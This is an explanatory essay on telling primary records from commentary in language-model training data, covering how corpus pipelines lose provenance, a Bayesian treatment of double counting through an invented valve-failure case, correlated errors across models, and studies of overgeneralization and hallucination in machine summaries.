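# Telling primary records apart from machine-written commentary in training data

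## Primary records, commentary and how a training corpus mixes them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting text from a training corpus, which its developers collect mostly from the public web. They measure the corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Such a corpus contains court rulings, scientific papers and accident reports, along with news stories about them, encyclopedia articles that cite them and summaries written by other language models. A person who reads the same claim in a report and in twenty articles about that report can usually work out that they all rest on one investigation. A model in training receives twenty-one texts after most of the information that would connect them has been lost.

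A *primary record* is a document, such as a court ruling or an instrument's readings, produced by the event, act or observation it is evidence for. *Commentary* is text, such as a summary, an explainer or an encyclopedia article, that takes its claims about its subject from other documents.

### What makes a document primary

Historians have long distinguished primary records from commentary. In UNT Libraries' *Scholars’ Definitions of Primary Sources*, Jacques Barzun held that a primary source gives "the words of the witnesses or first recorders of an event", and Robin Winks argued that a novice should not call a biography of George Washington a source, because another person has already distilled the data. The Society of American Archivists, in its dictionary entry *primary source*, likewise stresses the lack of intermediaries between an event and the report of it.

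Wikipedia's no original research policy sorts sources into three tiers. Primary sources are close to the event, such as a witness's account of a traffic accident or a paper in which scientists report their own experiment. Secondary sources analyse or interpret primary ones. Tertiary sources, including Wikipedia itself, summarize primary and secondary ones. For training data, secondary and tertiary sources can both be called commentary, because their claims about the event come from other documents.

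Whether a document is a primary source depends on how it is used. In *Primary or secondary source?*, Heather Nice gives the example of a 1946 painting of Nagasaki by Robert Alexander Graham, who did not witness the bombing. The painting is a secondary source for a historian studying what it was like to live through the bombing, but a primary source for one studying how artists responded to it. *PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's data model for describing where things come from, uses the same idea. It treats "primary source" as a relation between two things, because the same document can be a primary source for one text and not for another.

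Chat logs are the most important case here. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and the program saves the exchange. The saved answer is commentary on tenancy law, and perhaps poor commentary, but it is also an excellent primary record of what the chatbot told the tenant.

Public bodies already have to deal with such logs. Two broadcasters in Washington State asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs, and OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes staff using the chatbot for tasks including summarizing meeting notes. Each summary is commentary on the meeting, but the log containing it is a record of how the city did its work. *GovChat* has since collected 3,216 such conversations from 15 state and local jurisdictions for research on how government staff use chatbots. What an agency must legally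 keep also depends on how the material was used. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) treats exchanges as public records if they relate to public business. According to GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* makes federal record status depend on how an agency created, maintained and used the material.

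Closeness in time, which many older definitions rely on, is a poor test of whether web text is primary. Wikipedia's policy counts breaking news as primary, and archivists traditionally do the same for newspaper stories from the time of the event, even when the reporter pieced the story together from witnesses. But a program can publish a summary of a ruling a minute after the court posts it, and every claim in that summary still comes from the ruling.

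A primary record can also be wrong. Witnesses misremember and sensors drift, and the Society of American Archivists quotes a warning that primary sources are one person's subjective interpretation of what happened. In its no original research policy, Wikipedia tells editors to base articles mainly on secondary sources because interpreting raw material takes expertise, though it grants that a primary source is generally the best source for its own contents. A good historian may be more reliable on the causes of a war than any general's diary, but the historian's book does not add another eyewitness account.

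### Human or machine is a separate question

People often confuse the distinction between primary records and commentary with the one between human and machine authorship. Text is *machine-written* if a language model generated it or substantially rewrote it, regardless of where its claims came from. Humans and machines therefore each write both primary records and commentary.

| | Primary record | Commentary |
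|---|---|---|
| **Human** | A judge's ruling; an engineer's inspection notes | A newspaper explainer on the ruling; a textbook chapter |
| **Machine** | A temperature sensor's log; a computer-checked proof; a log of a chatbot's answers | A chatbot's summary of the ruling; an automatically generated page about the inspection |

Machines also make records. A sensor's log is machine-made but not machine-written, because no language model is involved. In a computer-checked proof, a program has verified every step of an argument written in a formal language. The file is the evidence for the theorem, whoever or whatever wrote it, and anyone can run the checker again. Some machine records are more open to checking than anything a person could write down. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released a language model with its pretraining data and a saved copy of the model from every hundredth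 step of training, and an outsider can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

Archivists' definitions of a record are broad enough to include logs written by a program. The Society of American Archivists quotes Geoffrey Yeo's view that the makers of a record may be participants, observers or "their authorized proxies", and a logging program fits the last description well enough. The same entry quotes the US statute on federal records, which covers "machine readable materials".

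A data pipeline that deleted all machine-written text and kept all human-written text would therefore lose some records and keep a great deal of commentary. Some documents are also hard to classify as human-written or machine-written. For example, an engineer may dictate inspection notes and have a model rewrite them, so the wording is the model's but the observations are the engineer's.

### An invented case: the defective valves

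In an invented example, a valve fails at a chemical plant. Investigators test twelve valves from the same batch and conclude in a published report that the batch was defective. They make no finding about any other batch. Twenty web pages about the accident follow. Eighteen of them, whether written by people or machines, are based either directly on the report or on another of the eighteen. The other two contain original interviews with people who had handled the valves.

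The invented report is the primary record for the claim about the batch, and Wikipedia's policy also lists investigative reports among primary sources. If the investigators had published their laboratory readings separately, those would be an even more direct record of the valves. The two interview pages are primary records of what the workers told the interviewer, but they are commentary wherever they retell the report.

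*Derivation* is the relation between a text and the document it was made from. W3C cautions that using one thing while making another does not amount to derivation. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas, and the painting does not derive from that colour. Similarly, one of the eighteen invented pages may link to the report even though its author read only a news story. The page then derives directly from the story and only indirectly from the report.

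### From quotation to synthesis

A text can be derived from another in several ways, which lose different information. W3C's model has types for quotation and revision (replacing an old version with a new one), but none for translation, paraphrase or summary, which cause much of the loss.

A quotation preserves the words but not their context. Someone can accurately quote the invented report's finding that "the batch was defective" and leave out the next sentence, on the other batches. For this reason, Wikipedia's policy forbids using even well-sourced material out of context. Translation keeps the order of the argument but can change the meaning of exact terms, since "defective" may be a legal category in one language and an everyday complaint in another. Paraphrase replaces the wording and often changes the degree of confidence, so that damage "consistent with" a casting fault becomes damage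 that a casting fault caused. A search for the original sentence also no longer finds the paraphrase.

Summaries usually first omit the number of valves, the test method and the limits of the finding, and a finding about one bad batch may become a claim that the manufacturer is bad. In *Where Provenance Ends, Knowledge Decays*, Jessica Talisman gives an example in which a chatbot rewords an official guideline on safe canning temperatures and a user posts the answer to a forum. Even if the post keeps the original numbers, forum readers cannot tell whether those numbers allow for altitude, acidity or jar size.

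Synthesis, the joining of several documents into one text, makes it harder to tell which claim came from which source, and it can produce a conclusion that none of them contains. In an example from Wikipedia's policy, one sentence sets the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace beside the fact that there have been 160 wars since its founding, which implies failure. Adding the word "only" before the figure makes the same two facts imply success. In the invented valve case, a page might join the report to a worker's remark about late inspections and conclude that managers knowingly ran bad valves, which neither document supports.

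### How a corpus loses track of its sources

A reader or a model could undo these confusions with *provenance*, which is information on who or what produced a text, when, and from which sources. Archivists have long organized their work around it. Talisman traces the principle to French regulations of 1841, which required archives to group records by the body that created them, and to the British archivist Hilary Jenkinson, who in 1922 wanted "an unblemished line of responsible custodians" for every record. The builders of a training corpus face other pressures, chiefly volume, and lose some provenance in most of their steps.

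Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies public web pages and publishes the copies in periodic snapshots. Each copy carries its web address and the time of the visit, which is not the date of publication. At this stage a page still has its byline, links and code. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that publishes its training data, began with 104 of these snapshots, containing 252.6 billion documents.

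Next, a program extracts the text by removing menus, advertisements and the page's code, including any markup that states where the text came from. *CuraWeb* (2026) also describes removing headers and footers, where many sites print the publisher's name. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compared their pipeline with four widely used ones (C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC) and found that none of the four extracts metadata such as the publication date. Their pipeline does, so that it can treat time-sensitive pages separately.

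Deduplication removes repeated text, which is common on the web. In *CuraWeb*, deleting exact copies shrank 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Ai2 first applied simple rules against spam, odd lengths and other languages, which left about 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies then left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. From each cluster of near-copies, Ai2 kept the one with the latest crawl date. That is a sensible way to get the current version of a page, but it is bad for provenance because a repost that Common Crawl visited last month can displace the original it visited years ago. Deduplication also misses reworded text. For its collection of PDF files, Ai2 looked for pairs at least 75% similar, and a one-page summary of a forty-page report falls far below that threshold. If the eighteen derived pages in the invented valve case are each worded differently,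 all eighteen stay in the corpus.

Quality filtering then favours some kinds of document over others. Ai2 trained a classifier to score web pages, using examples of good text from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from an internet forum, and from three collections of chatbot-style conversations. Such a classifier would probably score an explainer higher than a table of test results, though this is an inference from the examples, and Ai2 was not trying to separate records from commentary. Ai2 also dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, as many technical appendices are, and deleted web addresses from the references of those it kept. For example, these rules could remove a valve report full of measurements but keep a chatty article about it.

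Mixing determines how much of each kind of text the model is trained on. Ai2 repeats its highest-scoring web pages up to seven times, without marking the copies as repeats, and discards the lowest-scoring ones.

Pretraining, the first and largest round of training, removes even the label of the source a document came from. Donaghy and colleagues describe a program that picks a source at random, such as web, code or mathematics, and takes the next document from it. The program joins the documents end to end, with a separator token after each but no source name, then cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. A long report runs across several windows, and only the first contains the title page.

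Developers then finetune the model on smaller datasets chosen to shape its behaviour. Many of these datasets contain answers from other models. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn that this adds a second layer of unknown sources. They also note that the finished model's numerical parameters do not link back to the training data by default.

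Talisman concludes that language models strip provenance "systematically, architecturally and by design". That is fair for the parameters, but "by design" is an overstatement for the earlier stages. The losses there are mostly side effects of cleaning text with little computation, and Gan and colleagues' pipeline shows that a builder who wants to keep the publication date can do so. Some provenance also survives as ordinary prose. If the main text of one of the invented valve pages includes "according to the investigators' report", those words can reach the model unless a filter removes them first. Gan and colleagues' pipeline, for example, scores each sentence and drops the low-scoring ones.

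## How much a summary adds to the evidence of its source

In the invented valve case, eighteen of the twenty web pages rest on one investigation, and a reader or a model may encounter all eighteen. According to probability theory, someone who already has the investigation's report should be no more confident that the batch was defective after reading these pages.

### Weighing the report on its own

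Evidence supports a claim when it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures this support, is the first probability divided by the second. To update a belief, a person expresses it as odds and multiplies them by the ratio.

Suppose an engineer who has heard about the accident gives the batch a 0.2 chance of being defective, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The engineer also knows how good the investigators' tests are. They find a defect with probability 0.9 if there is one and with probability 0.15 if there is not. Their finding therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.15, or 6. It raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, and the probability from 0.2 to 0.6. (These numbers, like the case, are invented.)

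An official finding of a defect has a 0.6 probability of being true, which may seem low. Imagine 1,000 accidents like this one. In 200 of them the batch is defective, and the investigators find the defect in 180. In the other 800 the batch is sound, but the investigators wrongly find a defect in 120. So 180 of the 300 findings, or 60%, are true.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true at that confidence. An engineer who says 0.6 after each of the 300 findings is well calibrated, and one who says 0.99 is not. But an engineer who read no reports and said 0.2 about all 1,000 batches would also be calibrated, so calibration is not enough on its own. The Brier score penalises both overconfidence and ignoring the reports. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.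 *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) splits the expected score into an unavoidable part and the squared distance from the correct probability. For the 300 findings, the unavoidable part is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. An engineer who is practically certain of a defect adds about 0.4², or 0.16, and one who ignores the report and stays at 0.2 adds the same amount.

### The report screens off its summaries

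Suppose the writers of the eighteen pages, human or machine, knew about the valves only from the report. A writer who sees the finding there includes it with probability 0.95. The writer cannot tell whether the batch was defective or the investigators made a mistake, so the probability is the same in both cases. For anyone who has the report, each page therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.95, or 1, and adding all eighteen leaves belief at 0.6.

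The report is said to *screen off* the pages from the state of the valves. In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji define screening off as the condition in which, once a person knows whether the middle proposition is true, the evidence makes no further difference to the probability of the last one. Here the middle proposition is that the report contains the finding, and the last is that the batch was defective.

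A reader who instead treats every page as a separate investigation starts with odds of 1.5 to 1, multiplies them by 6 for each of the eighteen pages, and reaches about 150 trillion to 1. After only three pages, the reader's belief would be 0.997. This reader would be practically certain in 300 of the 1,000 imagined accidents, and wrong in 120 of those 300.

These assumptions can fail in real cases. A newspaper may have run its story partly because of a tip from the plant, in which case the story has a source besides the report. A lay reader may also not understand the report, and an explainer that teaches them what the test results mean is useful even though it contains no new facts about the valves.

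### When the report is missing

Suppose next that the report has gone offline and a reader has only one of the pages. The page includes the finding with probability 0.95 if the report contained it, and with probability 0.1 if the report did not, because the writer misread or invented something.

The finding can appear on the page by either route, so its probability is the sum of two terms. If the batch was defective, the probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.865. If the batch was sound, it is 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 0.2275. The ratio of the two is about 3.8, which raises the probability that the batch was defective from 0.2 to 0.49.

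A sign of lost evidence may not itself be evidence. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, discusses a counterexample by Fitelson. Someone draws a card and John sees it. Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John saw the ace of spades, and so has proof that the card is an ace. But the chance of an ace is still 1 in 13, because "black" also rules out the two red aces. Roche shows that evidence of evidence is evidence under screening off, and the valve page meets that condition because it bears on the valves only through the report.

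The page has a ratio of 9.5 for the claim that the report contained the finding (0.95/0.1), but only 3.8 for the claim that the batch was defective. Roche and Shogenji prove that support shrinks along such a chain by any of the thirteen measures of support they list, though their theorem does not determine how much. One of the thirteen measures the share of remaining doubt that evidence removes. These shares multiply along the chain, which makes the loss easy to calculate. The report removes half of the doubt about the defect, and the page removes about 72% of the doubt about whether the report contained the finding. The page therefore removes about 36% of the doubt about the defect, which again raises belief from 0.2 to 0.49. For a page whose writer read only another such page and made mistakes at the same rates, the ratio falls to 2.8 and belief to 0.42.

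With several pages, written separately from the report, the reader can become surer of what the report contained. If *n* pages all carry the finding, the ratio is:

(0.9 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.1ⁿ) / (0.15 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.85 × 0.1ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.1ⁿ shrinks much faster than 0.95ⁿ, and the ratio approaches 0.9/0.15, or 6.

| Pages with the finding | Ratio if a reader multiplies 3.8 each time | Resulting belief | Correct ratio | Correct belief |
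|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.49 | 3.8 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 0.78 | 5.65 | 0.586 |
| 3 | 55 | 0.93 | 5.96 | 0.598 |
| 18 | about 28 billion | practically 1 | just under 6 | just under 0.6 |

The pages' combined ratio cannot exceed the report's own ratio of 6, regardless of their number, contents or error rates. This is because the combined ratio is always a weighted average of 6, the ratio if the report had the finding, and 0.12, the ratio if it did not. A related result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, is that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Roche and Shogenji point out that this inequality concerns the average amount of information, while their own theorem covers a particular piece of evidence.

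### Witnesses, sensors and partial copies

Agreement between witnesses is good evidence when the witnesses are independent. Bovens and Hartmann argue in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that coherence between reports raises confidence, other things being equal, when the sources are independent and partially reliable. In *Testimony*, a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), they discuss how several independent witnesses can make an unlikely story more credible than a likely one. Suppose two plant workers who have never spoken both name valve 417, out of 1,000, as the one that leaked. If both were guessing, they would name the same valve only once in a thousand times.

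Philosophers disagree about how much agreement alone can support a claim. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, describes proofs by Huemer, Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann that under certain conditions coherence cannot raise the probability of a claim. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that such results, which concern witnesses whose individual testimony carries no weight, do not apply when the testimonies agree on incidental details.

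Among copies, a shared detail has the opposite meaning. If all eighteen valve pages misspell the manufacturer's name in the same way, they probably share a source. Newsrooms have a two-source rule for this reason, and it counts sources, not publications. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. It also found that reprints make some language models more likely to treat a claim as true.

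Engineers met double counting when they combined readings from several sensors. Two sensors that follow the same moving target share some noise, and a system that ignores this will underestimate the error in the target's estimated position. When nobody knows how strongly the errors are related, covariance intersection gives up some precision to avoid overconfidence. A related problem, "data incest", occurs when a network's own estimates return to it and are treated as new information. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, "A report is not always a new observation." Their model traces every report back to the distinct observations behind it and counts each observation once. It also accounts for the fact that two observations from the same source share that source's unknown reliability, so their evidence cannot simply be multiplied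 together.

Much real evidence falls somewhere between a copy and an independent observation. For measurements with normally distributed errors, *k* sources whose errors have correlation ρ are worth k/[1 + (k−1)ρ] independent ones. Shao and colleagues worked out the equivalent for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report from the same source is worth 0.53 of an independent report, and a third is worth 0.18. At 0.6, the second is worth 0.24 and the third 0.03, and at 1, neither adds anything.

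Counting each source once is therefore a rough rule that can discard useful evidence. The same calculations measured error as the mean squared distance from the correct probability. At a correlation of 0.3, using only the earliest report from each source gave a larger error (0.0235) than counting every report (0.0092). At 0.6, it gave a smaller error (0.0117 against 0.0209). Shao and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the rule, along with the exact degree of dependence. When the reports were independent, both models followed the rule almost perfectly and their answers got worse, because they had been combining the reports correctly without it.

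### When one model wrote every page

The figures in the table above hold only if any mistakes in the eighteen pages are independent. If one language model wrote all the pages, it may misread the same sentence in the same way each time. In the extreme case, all the pages rest on a single reading of the report, so their ratio stays at 3.8 and belief stays at 0.49 however many pages there are. If there is a 50% chance that the pages share a single reading, and otherwise the model reads the report afresh for each page, eighteen unanimous pages have a ratio of about 4.3 and justify a belief of 0.52.

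Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of sentences on which people disagree, but Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to the difficulty of the items.

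The same thing happens on questions with definite answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

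Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing model families does little to prevent shared errors. The chance that two models accept the same false claim depends on how often each is wrong and on how strongly their errors correlate. If one errs 10% of the time and the other 5%, they err together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent and 5% if the errors overlap completely. Across fifteen models, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the models' internal states were read another way.

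None of these experiments measured summaries, so their figures cannot be used directly in the valve calculation. They do make it unsafe to assume that two models misread a report independently. Reading the same sources can also make models less independent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, search corpus or tool may supply much less independent information than their three messages suggest.

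### What commentary can add

A summary of a lost report is useful, as the calculation above shows, but its ratio cannot exceed the report's. Commentary can exceed that limit when it includes information that did not come through the report.

Suppose a page reports that another laboratory tested more valves from the batch and also found a defect. If its tests have the same error rates as the first laboratory's and its mistakes are independent, the odds rise from 1.5 to 9 and belief from 0.6 to 0.9. The increase would be smaller if both laboratories used the same faulty instrument.

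The two invented pages with original interviews can also add evidence. A worker may remember that valves from the batch leaked during installation. If workers are twice as likely to remember leaks when a batch is defective as when it is not, belief that this batch is defective rises from 0.6 to 0.75, which is more than all eighteen summaries could raise it. A colleague's account from the same shift adds less if the two have talked about the leaks, and a worker who read the report before the interview may be partly repeating it.

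Expert criticism, by contrast, can change the weight of the report itself. Suppose an engineer points out that the test often mistakes corroded valves for defective ones, so that the investigators would find a "defect" in 45% of sound batches instead of 15%. The ratio then falls from 6 to 2, and belief falls from 0.6 to 0.33. The engineer has told the reader something about the test that the report left out, without observing any valves. A writer who rechecks the report's arithmetic and finds no mistakes also adds a little support, though the resulting page may look almost identical to one that only copies the conclusion and adds none.

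### How citations can build a belief without data

The valve case has a single record, but most scientific questions have several, and commentators choose which ones to repeat. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this selection affected the claim that muscle fibres in people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid and are injured by it. β amyloid is a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease.

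Greenberg collected 242 papers with statements on the claim and the 675 citations between them. He used the pattern of citations to identify the most authoritative papers, much as a search engine ranks web pages. Four of the top ten contained experimental data supporting the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. The four supportive papers and six critical papers received 214 citations in total, of which 94% went to the supportive papers.

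Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive citation paths, or chains leading from one paper to the next, grew 777-fold to 220,553. Four review papers from one research group, which had no data of their own, lay on 95% of all the paths. The critical findings had 28 paths by 2007.

The wording also became stronger. One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it but stated as fact that they come before other damage. Another team found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited that result as confirmation, and over ten years those citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

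In a simulation, Greenberg amended every supportive statement to acknowledge the critical data too. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities alongside the supportive ones. This is good evidence that selective citation produced the imbalance. Greenberg did not test whether the claim was false, however, and a single claim cannot show how common the pattern is. Later work found similar distortions elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes how believers in a type of lung surgery cited one another heavily but cited a sceptical paper only twice. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from the chemical were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers with negative results.

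Counting each source once does not correct for selective citation. If a second laboratory tested the invented valves with the same error rates and found no defect, that result would have a ratio of 0.1/0.85, or about 0.12, and the two investigations together should lower belief to 0.15. But if all eighteen pages mention only the original report, even a reader who correctly counts them as one source will still arrive at 0.6.

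### Whether origin matters if the text is accurate

One might object that tracking where text came from is unnecessary. Who wrote a sentence doesn't affect whether it is true, and rejecting a claim because of its origin is a fallacy. If the valve pages are accurate, a model should be able to learn from them without knowing their history.

The reply is correct for a single page. A perfectly accurate machine-written summary contains the finding exactly when the report does, so for this finding its ratio is 6, the same as the report's. Results from Shao and colleagues also give the reply some support, because reports with the same source label can still have independent errors, and discounting them for the label alone discards evidence.

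The reply fails when the reader finds a second page. Suppose it has the same wording as the first and is just as accurate. The reader's belief should rise to 0.9 if the second page summarizes a different investigation, but stay at 0.6 if it summarizes the same report. The reader can't tell which it is from the text or its accuracy, and so needs to know where the page came from. Accuracy even makes double counting worse, because a reader who counts each page as new evidence multiplies the odds by 6 for an accurate page and by only 3.8 for a sloppy one.

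An accurate summary of the report can also be wrong about the valves, because it repeats any mistake the investigators made, and in this case there is a 40% chance that they were wrong. Readers without the report cannot even check whether the summary matches it, and measured error rates for machine summaries are high enough to make that a practical problem.

If the investigators later discover that their instrument was faulty and withdraw the report, belief in its claim should fall back to 0.2. A reader who knows that eighteen pages depended on the report can discount them all at once, but one who kept only the claim and counted it eighteen times can't tell which support to remove.

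## Errors in machine summaries and how they spread

The valve calculations used made-up rates, with a page passing on the report's finding 95% of the time and inventing it 10% of the time. Real summaries have no single rate to replace these. Published figures range from errors in fewer than 2% of sentences to overstated conclusions in more than 70% of summaries. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked the models to do and what they counted as a mistake.

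### Conclusions broader than the source

A summary can claim more than its source without inventing anything. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this fault in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from broader journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarized 100 full medical articles.

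The coders looked for three changes: a finding about the patients in a trial becoming a claim about patients in general, without a qualifier such as "many" or "75%"; a past-tense result moving into the present tense; and a description becoming a recommendation. They labeled a text "generalized" if it had any of these features and "restricted" if it had none. Two people coded the texts, and a third, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

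One trial concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety that was not in the trial's conclusion.

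Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had generalized conclusions. The table shows how many of the summaries had generalized conclusions under each of three requests.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
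| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made every model here except Claude more likely to produce a generalized conclusion, and it roughly doubled the odds of one across the whole study. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, worked better. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

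The study compared machine summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new papers for other doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalized, for example, that odds ratio would put the machine summaries at about 68%, which is about 2.3 times the experts' share, not 4.85 times. The comparison did not include the other seven models. Experts writing for other experts also set a high standard, and a university press office promoting a discovery might do worse.

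A broader claim may still be true. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the wider claims were justified, and some of the changes they counted are small, such as "was associated with" becoming "is associated with". The increase also depended on the source text. Authors had already generalized in 88 of the 100 abstracts from the broader journals, and GPT-4 Turbo's summaries raised that number only to 91. For the medical abstracts, the same model's summaries raised it from 20 to 50.

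In the invented valve case, though, a broader claim would cover batches that nobody tested.

### Newer models and other definitions of error

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and all of those now have successors. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included very long documents and European laws in 24 languages. Crowd workers ranked one human summary and five machine summaries of each source without knowing which was which.

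The human summary beat each model's summary in 66% to 90% of pairings. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and for faithfulness to the source, but they rated GPT and Claude higher for coherence. A reader who judges a summary by how smoothly it reads may therefore prefer the less faithful one.

Earlier researchers had found that machine summaries contained fewer errors than human ones. Liu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over this finding to how an error is defined. Many tests count any statement missing from the source as a hallucination, even if it is true. This rule penalizes human writers, who often add background on purpose. In one of the five collections, which contained explanations of scientific papers for the public, human summaries scored below the models' average under the strict rule. Their scores recovered when the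 checkers compared each claim with outside knowledge.

Both definitions are useful. Suppose the writer of a valve page adds, correctly, that casting faults often cause leaks. A reader who wants true statements has no reason to object, but one who is tracking evidence needs to know that this sentence did not come from the report, because it should not be discarded if the investigators withdraw the report.

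Some tests find far fewer errors in machine summaries. For *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 machine learning papers with short lists of what each paper contributed. For about two thirds of the papers, Qwen3-4B, a very small model by current standards, wrote the list from the abstract and part of the introduction. Two annotators checked 223 of the model's items, from 50 papers, against the papers. On average, they rated 91.7% of the items fully supported and 8.3% partially supported. They found none unsupported, although a sample of this size cannot rule out a true rate of about 1%.

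Only 67% of the papers had a list in which every item was fully supported. This is close to the 68% expected if errors were independent, given that 91.7% of items were supported and lists averaged 4.5 items (0.917^4.5 ≈ 0.68). *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) cites a medical study by Asgari and colleagues with a much lower error rate. Clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major. By the same calculation, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one hallucination if these errors were independent.

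Williams's own results were worse. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, with instructions to use only each trial's registry record. One annotator scored a sample of 51 on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful), and no second person checked the scores. The summaries averaged 2.73 for handling statistics but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. Adding related research papers to the prompt raised an automatic faithfulness score by only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

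Differences between the tasks explain part of the gap between these results. A machine learning paper usually states its contributions in the introduction, so Qwen3-4B mostly had to restate them. A registry record consists of short fields, and a model that turns them into 150 to 200 words of advice for a patient has to fill in many details. The unit also matters, because a rate per sentence always looks lower than a rate per document. Models also differ under identical conditions, as the range from 31 to 89 in the table shows. An error rate from one study can therefore be used in the valve calculation only if the task, the definition and the model are similar.

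### When the model sees only the abstract

Many scientific papers are behind paywalls, so a model may have access only to a paper's abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) investigated whether abstracts alone would give a false impression of how certain the findings are.

Thelwall gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B full articles from eight journals. The model rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Between 193 and 2,955 articles per journal had all three ratings. In six of the journals, which covered subjects from agronomy to healthcare, the discussion was the most cautious section, and the difference was statistically significant in most cases. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections were about equally confident.

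Thelwall concludes that a model relying on abstracts risks overconfidence. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it directly, because GPT-OSS always received the whole article and nobody measured how confident a model's answers become when it has only the abstract.

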